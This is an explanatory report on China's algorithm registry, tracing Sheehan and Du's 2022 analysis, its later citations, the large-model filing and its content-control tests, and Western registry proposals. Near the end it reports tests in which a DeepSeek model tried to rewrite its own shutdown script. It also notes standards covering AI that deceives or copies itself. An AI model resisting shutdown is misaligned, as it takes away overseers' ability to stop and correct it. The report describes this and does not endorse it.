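# How Western AI policy received Sheehan and Du's analysis of China's algorithm registry

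## What Sheehan and Du found in the registry's user manual

China's algorithm registry is a mandatory government filing system for algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has run it since March 2022. In December of that year, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, published a short commentary on the registry, *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022). The commentary draws on the user manual for companies filling in the forms. Matt Sheehan is a Carnegie fellow who studies China's AI industry and the policies that govern it, and Sharon Du was a James C. Gaither Junior Fellow in Carnegie's Asia program. They wrote partly for policymakers outside China, because they expected other governments to face the same question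 soon of whether a regulator can learn enough about an algorithm to keep it within acceptable bounds.

### The 2022 rules and the duty to file

The registry came out of rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that picks which video, headline, product or delivery job an app shows its user next. The CAC and three other agencies issued the rules on December 31, 2021, and they took effect on March 1, 2022. In January 2022, Sheehan described the CAC in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (2022) as the strongest of three Chinese bodies competing to govern AI, and the one most concerned with how AI spreads information. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), he traced that concern to 2017, when the Communist Party turned against ByteDance's news apps because algorithms chose what their readers saw.

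China's regulation on recommendation algorithms requires companies to promote "mainstream value orientations" and keep illegal content from spreading. Other articles address complaints from users and workers. Apps must let people turn off recommendations, sellers may not use algorithms to discriminate unreasonably on price, and delivery platforms must protect their riders' pay and rest.

Article 24 requires companies to file if their recommendation services have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". These phrases come from DigiChina's English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). A company has ten working days from launch to submit its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. It must report any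 later change within ten working days. The CAC or one of its provincial offices then has thirty working days to issue a filing number, which the company must display in its app or on its website. A company that refuses to file or lies in its filing risks a suspension of updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $15,000 at the time).

As written, the rules require registration, which means telling the government about a model or its developer, rather than licensing, which means getting the government's approval before developing or releasing a model. Under Article 25, the government can refuse a filing only if the paperwork is incomplete, and the company has usually launched its service by then. The pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, drew the same inference from the ten-day deadline. The rules do contain one true license, in Article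 13, which requires a company to get a permit before offering online news.

The distinction has proved less clear in practice than in the text. Chinese lawyers still dispute the legal nature of the filing, according to Liu (2025) in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, an article on the difficulties of the duty to file. The CAC later added a stricter large-model filing for public-facing generative AI, which includes government tests before release.

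A model registry is a government database of AI models, and Western proposals usually limit it to the most capable ones. China's registry instead includes algorithms because of their influence over the public, so a simple program that ranks headlines qualifies, but a powerful model used only in the laboratory does not.

### Thirty public entries

Outsiders first saw the filings on August 12, 2022, when the CAC released a list of thirty algorithms from 24 companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The law firm Linklaters counted 37 apps, 11 websites and 4 mini programs that used them. Its lawyers noted in *China's first batch of algorithm filings revealed* that the list went well beyond news and social media. It included algorithms for recommending jobs, dispatching meals and turning speech into text. The lawyers could not tell why the list was so broad, whether companies were being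 cautious or officials were reading the rules broadly.

Each algorithm also had a public page, usually a single sheet with six short answers under headings such as "Algorithm Fundamentals". Sheehan and Du found these answers almost empty, and they took Weibo as their example. Weibo, a microblogging platform, had filed the algorithm behind "hot search", its list of trending topics. The CAC's table, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), has a one-line statement of purpose for it: ranking popular content by what users search for, discuss and pass on. The description that Sheehan and Du quoted from the fuller page comes down to this:

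*hot-search score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient*

The formula doesn't specify how Weibo measures any of the four quantities, or over what period. Sheehan and Du wrote that someone who had never studied the algorithm could more or less have guessed the formula. It also has no term for human intervention, although Article 11 requires platforms to set up manual intervention and to prominently feature material in line with official values in hot-search lists. Tencent was more open about intervention. Its entry for the top stories in Tencent News, in the same CAC table, gives an "intervention strategy" as the means of ranking.

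Some pages gave more detail. *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, a Pekingnology newsletter piece from the same month, translates the page for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. ByteDance listed the clicks, viewing time, likes and other behavior that feed its model, but it named no dataset. It also described how it mixes in random and unfamiliar videos so that users do not see only one kind of content.

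Companies drafted these texts themselves, since Article 24 has them submit proposed wording for publication, so a vague page was poor evidence of how much the CAC knew. Zhai Wei, a competition-law scholar in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that the companies had given the regulator much more detail than it published. It was unclear from the Bloomberg story, which TechCentral carried, how much of their underlying software the companies had shown officials in private. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told McGregor (2022), in *China’s Big Tech built some of the world’s most powerful algorithms*, that the CAC's access to code was "a big question mark".

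Interconnected's *So Which Algorithms Do the Chinese Regulators Have* was less careful. It said that a major regulator had, for the first time, "gained access to the algorithms", and argued that because ByteDance shares algorithms across its apps, the CAC now effectively had TikTok's as well. Whether that was right mattered a good deal to American readers already suspicious of TikTok.

### What the manual added

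Anyone could download the manual from a link on the registry's landing page. Sheehan and Du read it closely, especially its screenshots, which show pages of the form that only a filing company would otherwise see.

The most informative screenshot shows a page titled "Detailed Algorithm Attribute Information". It has fields for the name of each open-source and self-built dataset the company used to train the model, and for the source of that data. The company must also state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. On another page, the company uploads a security self-assessment, its own report on the algorithm's risks, as a PDF. The public entries include none of this information. The manual shows only the titles of two further sections, "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism", because it has no screenshots of those pages.

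Sheehan and Du concluded that the registry required companies to disclose training data and assess their own security. Nobody could have learned of either requirement from the public pages. They also concluded that the state did not appear to be getting direct access to the algorithms or their code, contrary to what some observers had assumed, and added that further reporting supported this.

The first half of that finding was partly known already. Bloomberg's August story had listed the self-assessment, the question about biometric data and the sources of training data among the non-public information companies submit, and Pekingnology had gone through the same manual field by field. Sheehan and Du treated the listing of datasets as a requirement, but according to Pekingnology, the whole section on training data is optional. If Pekingnology is right, the most striking item in the commentary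 is much less significant. Article 24 does not settle the matter, because its list omits training data but ends with "other such information".

The second half is better supported, at least for routine filings. A form with no visible place for source code is decent evidence that companies were not handing code over through it. But the CAC can also request information through security assessments under Article 28, during which companies must give inspectors the technical and data support they need. Zhai expected the regulator to collect basic information for now and to request more if it investigated a violation. Sheehan and Du wrote that direct access "does not appear to be the case", which allows for this possibility.

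The manual is good evidence of what the regulator asks for, but it cannot show what companies enter, whether any official checks the answers, or whether the CAC has ever rejected a filing. The self-assessment is the clearest example. Sheehan and Du knew that companies uploaded it as a PDF, but they had never seen one, and they wrote that it could be anything from cursory to comprehensive.

Sheehan and Du also could not tell what "security" in its title meant. The Chinese word, *anquan*, covers both "security" and "safety". They thought it might well include control over public expression, since much of the 2022 rules concerns the spread of information. At least one algorithm on the August list was a censorship tool, which supported this reading. Baidu had registered software that scans users' posts on its forums and other services to find and deal with illegal content. But Sheehan and Du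 allowed for other meanings, such as the misuse of generative AI or adversarial attacks, in which someone crafts inputs to make a model fail. Their commentary had therefore already raised the question of censorship before Western readers cited it against the registry.

### Comparisons with Europe and with model cards

Sheehan and Du cited the European Union's Digital Services Act as a legal parallel. The act, then new, requires audits of recommendation algorithms and more transparency about them. Nobody had yet seen what disclosures under it would look like, so Sheehan and Du could only name it as a second experiment to watch alongside China's.

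Sheehan and Du found a closer comparison in model cards, short documents that developers publish about a machine-learning model. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto had proposed the format. A typical card describes what input the model is meant for, where it is likely to fail and how well it performs. Model cards and the Chinese filings overlap considerably, since both can cover a model's architecture, uses, training data and handling of sensitive data.

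Model cards are mainly about performance, and they address bias by comparing a model's results across demographic groups, whereas the Chinese filings are mainly about security. Some filings address harm to a vulnerable group, such as the migrants who deliver food, but bias is not their main concern. The final rules also dropped a draft ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags," as Graham Webster pointed out in his notes to the DigiChina translation.

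A model card is also written for both experts and lay readers, while the registry has one filing for the government and a less detailed one for the public. A later guide from the Guangzhou city government, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, makes the same division. It lists four documents for an algorithm filing: a signed undertaking, an account of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, the self-assessment, and the text for publication. Only the last is written for citizens, and in Sheehan and Du's account nobody invites citizens to judge an algorithm's bias for themselves. The government decides what counts as security and what counts as a risk to it. They wrote that the registry both reflected and reinforced the Party's position as "the ultimate arbiter of these questions". An official elsewhere who copied the form would still have to decide who should judge the algorithms.

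### A weak first version as scaffolding

Sheehan and Du had two doubts about whether the registry could work. The first, which applies to every country, is that even the developers of deep-learning systems, often called black boxes, cannot easily explain a given prediction or recommendation. Research on interpretability, which tries to explain these systems, was far from producing anything regulators could use. A company might fill in every field truthfully and still leave the CAC with little idea of how its algorithm would behave.

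Sheehan and Du also suggested that the CAC's staff might lack the expertise to understand what the agency was collecting. They cited one anecdote, a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their technology to officials.

Sheehan and Du still saw value in the registry. Before it existed, they argued, Chinese officials "didn't know what they didn't know". Even a basic record of the country's influential algorithms would show the CAC where it lacked information and serve as "scaffolding" for further demands on companies. The rules lend this some support. Article 23 commits the CAC and its partner agencies to grading providers by their influence on opinion, their number of users and the importance of their data, which officials would struggle to do without a list of providers and their algorithms.

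Sheehan and Du cited the Chinese internet as a precedent. The government's early attempts to control online access and social media had looked clumsy, and observers often called them futile. But officials kept learning about the technology and the industry, and tightened the rules until the result suited them. Sheehan and Du left open whether the CAC could do the same with algorithms. Their own point about black boxes is one reason it might not, since in 2022 not even the engineers who had built a deep-learning model could read it the way a censor reads and judges a post.

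## Who cited the analysis and what they used it for

At least three later works cite Sheehan and Du's commentary directly, but only one, a paper by Sheehan, uses what he and Du learned from the user manual. Other authors have cited the commentary for an example of a national registry and for a criticism that Sheehan and Du mentioned only to cast doubt on it. These authors cited Sheehan's longer papers from 2023 and 2024 for more important points.

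### A footnote on national registries

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that national governments keep registries of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The report cites the commentary only in note 324 of more than 340, to support its mention of "China's model registry" in a passage on whether a city, a country or an international body should run such a registry. The other national examples are the US Food and Drug Administration's registries of food products and medical devices. The passage also gives New York, Amsterdam and Helsinki as examples of cities, and the EU's planned database of high-risk systems as an international example.

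The citation is accurate in that the CAC is a national agency, but "model registry" is a loose label for the algorithm registry that Sheehan and Du described.

To explain what the registry is for, McKernon and colleagues cited Sheehan's 2023 paper instead, in note 65. They wrote that the registry's main purpose is to manage generative AI's effect on public opinion and prevent social disruption. Sheehan called information control the overriding goal of China's AI rules, but he traced the registry to the rules on recommendation algorithms, which China issued eleven months before ChatGPT's release. Their description fits the registry of 2024 better than the one the CAC first set up.

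The commentary would have been more useful to McKernon and colleagues in their survey of existing registries, where they wrote that the American, European and Chinese schemes "do not include requirements for rich information sharing". For China, they listed the provider's name, the field of application and the self-assessment report, all of which come from the text of the rules. Sheehan and Du's main finding was that the form goes further than the rules, with fields for the name and source of every training dataset. McKernon and colleagues wanted their proposed registry to collect the amount, type and provenance of training data, and a source in their notes described a version of one of these fields that China's form already had.

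This would not have overturned the conclusion McKernon and colleagues reached. The form, as Sheehan and Du described it, has no field for the computing power used in training or the results of safety tests, and they wanted both. If Pekingnology was right that the section on training data is optional, the form is weaker still. But their readers would have learned that the Chinese government asks for more than its published rules suggest.

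### The word "futile"

Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, compared China's registry with the UK's, in which public bodies publish records of the algorithms they use. They review earlier research, which they say deals largely with Europe, the UK and the US, and describe critics who see many registers as "transparency theater". They write that entries are often so general that individuals and regulators struggle to assess or challenge an algorithm's decisions, and that "some even describe these initiatives as 'futile'". They cite only Sheehan and Du's commentary for the "futile" description.

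Sheehan and Du used the word "futile" once, in their closing paragraph, where they compared the push to regulate algorithms with China's early attempts to control internet access and social media. "In both cases", they wrote, the government's efforts "appeared ham-fisted and were often described as futile". The two cases are most likely internet access and social media. They could also be the early internet controls and the new push on algorithms, in which case Sheehan and Du were reporting that some people had called the algorithm push futile too.

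Futility is not Sheehan and Du's own conclusion on either reading. Their next sentence begins with "But" and describes how the government tightened its controls until they served its ends. They were warning readers not to dismiss a clumsy start, and were writing about China, not about registers in general.

The commentary partly supports the first half of Pi and colleagues' sentence, but Sheehan and Du complained only about vague entries on the public pages, not about what the regulator receives.

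The slip barely affects Pi and colleagues' argument, since they take no position on whether registers work. It matters more for the commentary, because readers who know it only from this citation would count Sheehan and Du among the critics of registers. Their view was actually close to one that Pi and colleagues reach themselves, that a register can help regulators understand a whole field even when its individual entries are poor. Sheehan and Du had written of a "skeletal understanding of influential algorithms".

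### How "scaffolding" became Sheehan's idea

Later in the same paper, Pi and colleagues call China's registry a form of "regulatory scaffolding", a reusable structure to which officials can add requirements as they build expertise. They correctly credit the phrase to Sheehan's July 2023 paper, which contains the exact phrase and the fuller idea, but the image goes back to the December 2022 commentary.

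In the commentary, the registry was scaffolding for further demands on companies for information. In 2023, Sheehan applied the metaphor to lawmaking instead. He said ministries could write the registry into one regulation after another and adjust its requirements as they went, which would make each new rule easier to create. He thought this would be especially useful for the national AI law that China was then preparing.

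By then, he had more regulations to draw on. Two weeks before the commentary came out, China had finalized its rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated or AI-altered media. In April 2023, the CAC published draft rules on generative AI. Both sets of rules directed companies to the same registry.

Sheehan also distinguished the value of the registry from the value of the information companies file in it. He wrote that the information "may or may not prove to be useful to regulators", but that the tool could still serve as scaffolding. This idea holds even if the CAC cannot make sense of the filings. It also sets a lower standard for success, since ministries can reuse a form even if they learn very little from it.

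Sheehan also took a kinder view of the CAC's meeting with ByteDance, which the commentary had cited as a sign that the agency might lack expertise. The 2023 paper describes such meetings as awkward but probably necessary, because officials get to know the companies, find the gaps in their own knowledge, and can then train or hire people to fill them. Sheehan presented all this partly as a lesson for other governments, which the commentary had only hinted at.

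The third direct citation is a hyperlink in Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024). The passage containing it retells the findings from the manual, in places almost word for word. In the 2024 paper, however, companies are "asked to" provide the list of datasets, which the commentary treated as a requirement. The later wording is safer if that part of the form is optional.

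Sheehan also partly answered a question the commentary had left open about what a security self-assessment contains. He thought the reports were probably modeled on a 2018 CAC document on security assessments for online services that can influence public opinion. He said most of the filing was secret because of concerns over trade secrets.

In the 2024 paper, Sheehan also traced where the idea of a registry may have come from. The earliest public call for one that he could find came in 2016, after a student died following bogus medical treatment found through a Baidu advertisement. Liu Deliang, a legal scholar, argued that without a registry nobody could tell whether Baidu had tampered with its search results for money. Another possible inspiration was New York City's directory of algorithms used by city agencies, which an expert mentioned while advising the CAC on the 2022 rules. Sheehan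 concluded that the registry had since grown from a simple means of limited transparency into "a flexible, multipurpose tool of AI governance".

An author who had the 2024 paper had little need for the commentary. Pi and colleagues list the paper among existing studies of China's registry but leave out the commentary. They also cite the paper, with two other works, for the registry's "top-down supervisory logic". They were writing about how the CAC supervises companies and Sheehan about who shaped the rules, so the citation is only a little at odds with his main argument that China's AI rules did not come down as edicts from Party leaders.

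Sharon Du is not an author of either of the longer papers, so anyone who cites them for the scaffolding idea or the contents of the manual names only Sheehan. In the acknowledgments of his 2024 paper, Sheehan thanks three people for comments, but not Du. Her name is on the page the hyperlink leads to, but only readers who follow the link will see it. In Pi and colleagues' references, Du's name appears only on the work they cite for "futile", and in McKernon and colleagues' notes, only on the work they cite as an example of a national registry. The press also came to Sheehan through the later work. The Wire China, a business news site, introduced him in a 2023 interview as the author of the July paper.

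None of this shows who first thought of the scaffolding image, which appeared in a text Sheehan and Du wrote together. But the image is the part of their analysis that has lasted best, and only one of them is now credited with it.

### A Carnegie proposal that left China out

On July 12, 2023, two days after Sheehan's paper, Carnegie published *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), which argued that governments should require the developers of the largest models to register them. At the time, Gillian Hadfield was a legal scholar at the University of Toronto and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was Carnegie's president. Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publishing company.

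Their text never mentions China's registry. As precedents, they cite the registration of corporations, securities brokers, companies that handle nuclear materials, and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The only foreign AI law they discuss is the EU's AI Act, then still a draft. They object that it would make developers put details of their models in a public database, and they want companies to disclose such details to the government in confidence instead.

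China already had a registry that worked roughly this way. Hadfield and colleagues also wanted descriptions of training data but would have left the models and data files with the companies, much as China's registry did in Sheehan and Du's account. Hadfield and colleagues expected a registry to build a "nucleus of capacity and expertise" among officials and to prepare for licensing where it proved necessary, which is close to what Sheehan meant by scaffolding.

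Carnegie's president argued for a national registry without using Carnegie's own research on a country that already had one. The omission does not show that he and his co-authors were unaware of China's registry. The resemblance between the two designs is not evidence of borrowing either, because confidential government registers are an old device and the precedents listed in the proposal are enough to explain its design.

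Fourteen months later, the same three people were involved in a proposal that did discuss it, *AI Model Registries*. Hadfield wrote it with McKernon and others, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly are listed as collaborators. McKernon and colleagues gave China's registry its own paragraph and cited both the commentary and Sheehan's 2023 paper. They also thanked Scott Singer for his comments, and Singer later wrote with Sheehan about China's rules on AI companions. Sheehan's work may have reached them through Singer, through Carnegie or through a literature search.

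Citations are a poor guide to this kind of influence. Note 324 would count as a citation in any database, but McKernon and colleagues could have deleted it without changing their proposal, because the Food and Drug Administration's registries are an equally good national example. A policymaker who learned about the user manual from a briefing or a conversation would leave no citation. The Living Library, an online digest, also reposted the opening of Sheehan and Du's text under both their names, which brought it to more readers but does not show that any of them used it.

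Bit Wise, whose article on the registry draws on interviews from April to June 2024, thanked Sheehan for feedback on a draft.

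## What later evidence showed about how the registry works

Sheehan and Du had only a blank form to work from. Later evidence suggests that the CAC merely keeps a record of most algorithms but in practice licenses public chatbots and tests them mainly for what they say.

Much of the later evidence comes from interviews that Bit Wise held in 2024, for the newsletter ChinaTalk, with several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the registration process. Bit Wise also read official documents and Chinese legal commentary. These sources contradicted one another on some points, but a common theme was that the procedures were informal and kept changing.

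By then, many generative AI companies faced two filings. Article 17 of China's 2023 rules on generative AI mentions only a security assessment and the algorithm filing that already existed. The CAC had added the large-model filing in practice. One Chinese lawyer said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." Lawyers spoke of a "dual registration system", a term the CAC did not use. The only public hint of the new procedure was that the CAC announced large-model filings separately from the others.

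### One chatbot, two filings

A company that wants to open a chatbot to the public usually starts by completing the algorithm filing online. According to Pi and colleagues, the company submits its business license, names a person responsible for the algorithm, describes the model and uploads a security self-assessment. It also reports where in the app users encounter the algorithm, how many people use the app each month and how it protects minors. This stage is the last one for many products, and Bit Wise's sources called it relatively easy and largely a formality.

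A public chatbot has to go on to the large-model filing. Bit Wise's sources disagreed over whether the company applies for this or waits for the CAC to ask. Either way, it has to submit several attachments, including:

- a security self-assessment
- the model's service agreement
- the rules for labeling its training data
- a list of keywords that it blocks
- the questions it used to test the model

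The company then creates test accounts so that the provincial cyberspace office can try the chatbot before the public does. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced these tests, but Bit Wise could not find out to whom. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company fine-tunes the model (trains it further to change its behavior) and the testers try again. This can take several rounds.

Bit Wise's sources also disagreed over whether provincial offices run tests themselves or just pass on the paperwork. According to a later news story excerpted in Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, the local office forwards each application to the central CAC for final approval. The CAC appears to stay in touch with the company after the launch, as it does with online platforms.

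No official document says what the testers look for. All the insiders Bit Wise talked to expected content security, meaning control over the chatbot's output, to be central.

In 2022, Sheehan and Du concluded that the state was not getting direct access to algorithms or their code. The test accounts partly change that finding. Nothing in Bit Wise's description suggests that officials now receive code, but they can question the finished model. This also avoids part of the black-box problem, because officials can read a model's answers without understanding how it works.

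By August 2024, according to the CAC, 190 models had completed the large-model filing. The government publishes only successful filings, so it is unknown how many other models had been submitted without success. In May, the Chinese tech news outlet 36Kr had estimated that China had 305 models and that about 45 percent of them had filed successfully. But academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. The CAC's power therefore lies in delaying companies, some of which may have spent a long time adjusting and resubmitting their models.

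### Registration on paper, licensing in practice

Bit Wise tried to resolve a disagreement between two scholars. Angela Huyue Zhang, who studies Chinese regulation, cited lawyers who had observed that many AI firms now "merely" had to file their security assessments with a local CAC office and did not need a license to launch. Sheehan wrote in his 2024 paper that regulators treated the process "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process", because they withheld acceptance until satisfied that a model was safe and secure.

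The two tracks explain part of the disagreement, since Zhang's description sounds like the algorithm filing and Sheehan's matches the large-model filing. But Zhang was probably not describing only the easier track. She was writing about AI firms that launch public services, and these firms usually have to go through the stricter track. She also mentioned local offices, whereas companies complete the algorithm filing through a national website.

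Timing may explain some of the remaining disagreement. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules referred to an older security assessment, introduced in 2018, that would have involved the police as well as the CAC. The final rules dropped it, and Zhang's "now merely" may reflect that change. Procedures also varied between companies and from month to month, so her lawyers and Sheehan's sources could both have been right about the cases they knew.

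For public chatbots, Sheehan's description is more accurate, because a company that cannot launch until the CAC accepts its filing effectively needs a license. This requirement applies to releasing a service to the public. Nothing in Bit Wise's account suggests that a company needs approval to train a model or use it internally. Sheehan commented on a draft of Bit Wise's article, but the evidence for the test accounts and retraining comes from Bit Wise's own research.

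Even the algorithm filing can delay a launch. The 2022 rules let a company file after its launch, but Pi and colleagues report that some app stores now require a filing number before they list a new app. Pi and colleagues call the Chinese system as a whole "pre-market approval", which is too broad because, by their own comparison of the two tracks, the algorithm filing gets a procedural check online and only large models get a substantive review.

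Zhang's description now best fits a third, lighter procedure. An app that simply calls a model someone else has filed only has to register with the local CAC office. Pi and colleagues describe this as record-keeping, with no substantive approval beforehand.

### What the entries and templates add

Pi and colleagues studied 17 Chinese documents, including the user manual that Sheehan and Du had read and seven official templates for the security self-assessment. They also analyzed the registry's public entries, which took some work because the CAC releases them in batches of Word files and offers no way to search them.

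By November 2025, the registry had 5,822 entries from 3,787 companies and other entities. It had begun with news feeds and delivery apps, but about 87 percent of its entries were now for generative AI: 67.3 percent for services to the public and 20 percent for technical support to other businesses. Tencent had the most entries, with 33, but 76 percent of the entities had filed only one algorithm. Subsidies may explain some of the growth, since Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

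These are algorithm filings, and far fewer products have gone through the stricter track. The percentages imply about 5,080 entries for generative AI, while MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the number of services that had completed the national generative AI filing at 748 by the end of 2025. The two counts don't match one to one, since Baidu, for example, has separate algorithm filings for the consumer and business versions of its ERNIE model. Still, the gap fits Bit Wise's finding that many products stop after the first stage.

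The data also support Sheehan and Du's argument that even a basic registry would show officials who was building what. DeepSeek first appears in the batch from June 2024, seven months before it released the model that made it famous.

The templates show part of what Sheehan and Du could not find out about the self-assessment. Recommendation, search, content filtering, ranking and scheduling algorithms each have their own template, and generative AI has two, one for companies that serve the public and one for companies that serve other businesses. All seven require measures to reduce risks and protect users' rights. Companies that recommend, search or rank content must also show how they keep it diverse. Those with scheduling algorithms, such as delivery platforms, must evaluate the algorithm's decisions. Only the generative AI templates require measures for data security.

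The meaning of "security" in the registry varies with the type of algorithm. Pi and colleagues found that the requirements for recommendation and ranking focus on bias, manipulation and users' autonomy. This is more attention to bias than Sheehan and Du had seen in the public filings. The requirements for generative AI focus on national security, misinformation and harmful output.

Pi and colleagues also list data sources among the core information companies must submit. This supports Sheehan and Du over Pekingnology on whether companies must disclose training data, although Pi and colleagues do not discuss whether a company can leave the field blank. Their list also includes "algorithm logic" and "risk mitigation," which probably correspond to the two sections that the 2022 manual named but did not show.

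The templates don't show whether anyone checks the answers. Pi and colleagues could not observe how officials verify a filing or whether they have the capacity to do so. There is some reason to doubt that they can. Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, cites an anonymous tech worker in Beijing who argued that companies can train on data that breaks the rules and hide this from regulators.

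### What counts as a risk

Convergence Analysis, a research group that reviewed AI regulation in the US, the EU and China in 2024, concluded that China's registry appears to be "first and foremost a tool" for aligning algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social agendas. Its evidence was the scope of the rules, which focus on algorithms that recommend or generate content for the public.

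The tests are better evidence of the registry's purpose. China's national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. The law does not require companies to follow it, but its introduction ties it to the filing process. Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for the large-model filing. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it.

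An appendix lists 31 risks in training data and generated content. Companies are expected to build a library of keywords, a bank of general test questions, and a bank of questions that the model should refuse to answer. The minimum numbers for each risk give a good idea of the priorities:

| Category | Risks | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk | Refusal questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
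| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property | 5 | no minimum | 20 | no minimum |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | no minimum | 20 | no minimum |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | no minimum | 20 | no minimum |

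Only three of the eight risks in the first category are plainly political, although political content gets the most attention. These are subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or social instability. Three others cover terrorism, ethnic hatred, and violence or pornography, which many platforms outside China also restrict. The last two, false information and anything else the law prohibits, are broad enough to include political speech. Two of the seven risks to other people's rights concern privacy and personal data. None of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon.

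The pass mark also suits content control better than preventing disasters. At least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. This is a reasonable way to measure how often a chatbot says something unwanted, but it would be a poor safeguard against a danger that could come from a single answer. Bit Wise noted that the May 2024 draft of the standard did not require red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into misbehaving.

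Companies run all of these tests themselves or choose an outside agency to do so, and the authorities also run their own. The draft standard required a model to refuse more than 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. NetEase, which sells compliance services, said provincial offices often demanded higher scores than those in the standard. It advised companies to aim for at least 97 percent and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of the required 2,000.

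Companies also need at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot cannot pass by refusing everything sensitive. Officials presumably want it to give approved answers on these subjects.

Some of the standard has little to do with content. Companies must check their models for backdoors, audit their code, and monitor what users type for adversarial attacks, which Sheehan and Du had suggested as one possible meaning of *anquan*. The Chinese drafters translated *anquan* in the title as "security", but the translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology chose "safety" because most of the text is about preventing accidents rather than deliberate abuse.

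Convergence's verdict therefore describes public chatbots well, but not the scheduling algorithms that assign work to delivery riders, since the template for those algorithms has no section on governing content.

An earlier document did mention more extreme dangers. In February 2024, TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which companies were supposed to follow when they filed. The committee told them to pay close attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. According to Bit Wise, the document gave no further details on these risks, and the draft national standard three months later left them out. The final standard's list of risks does not include them either.

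### The registry in late 2026

The number of services that have completed the large-model filing has kept growing. It was 988 by June 30, 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Approves Massive Wave of AI Services* (2026), and 1,245 by October 31, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 apps and features that call a filed model.

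In September and October, 133 services completed the filing, or about two a day. In 2024, when the total was still below 200, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and might limit the full process to high-risk models. The faster pace since then could reflect lighter tests, more testers at the CAC, or better-prepared companies.

One of the 133 offers human-like interaction. China's rules on such services had taken effect only in July, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. Sheehan expected the scaffolding to work this way.

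It is less clear whether the filing now tests for frontier risks, the severe dangers that the most capable models might pose. Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of these risks, including AI that escapes human control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). But Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a safety benchmark the authorities began building in the summer addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

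The CAC's testers may check for dangerous capabilities anyway, because the large-model filing has often gone beyond the written rules. Companies' publications reveal little about this. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021 and found published safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested the others privately.

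The CAC could probably use the filing to hold back a dangerous model, since it already withholds acceptance from chatbots whose answers it dislikes. That would keep the service from the Chinese public, but the model might still spread, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Anyone with enough computing power can then download and run the model. The national standard's definition of a provider, someone who offers a service through interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces "etc.", does not mention weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued that China had not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

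For now, developers make some of that decision themselves. On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a policy of approving a model's online service separately from the release of its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). About a week earlier, the safety organization Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 percent of tests with the provider's filters on and in 40 percent with them off. An official with a test account might see only the filtered version, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters.

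## How Western registration and licensing schemes compare, and the dispute over learning from China

China's large-model filing lets officials hold back a chatbot until its answers satisfy them. The main Western laws on frontier AI don't give officials that power before a release. They require developers to provide information, though they differ in how much they require and who can read it. But the best-known Western proposal for a model registry would let a government switch off a model after its release, so the proposal is closer to licensing than its name suggests.

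### Registries with an off-switch

Under the plan Hadfield and colleagues published in 2023, developers would tell a secure government office how large a model is, how they trained it and what they know it can do. The requirement would start slightly above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so a bank that bought a chatbot service could ask the seller for evidence of registration. A developer that filed deceptive information would at least lose its registration.

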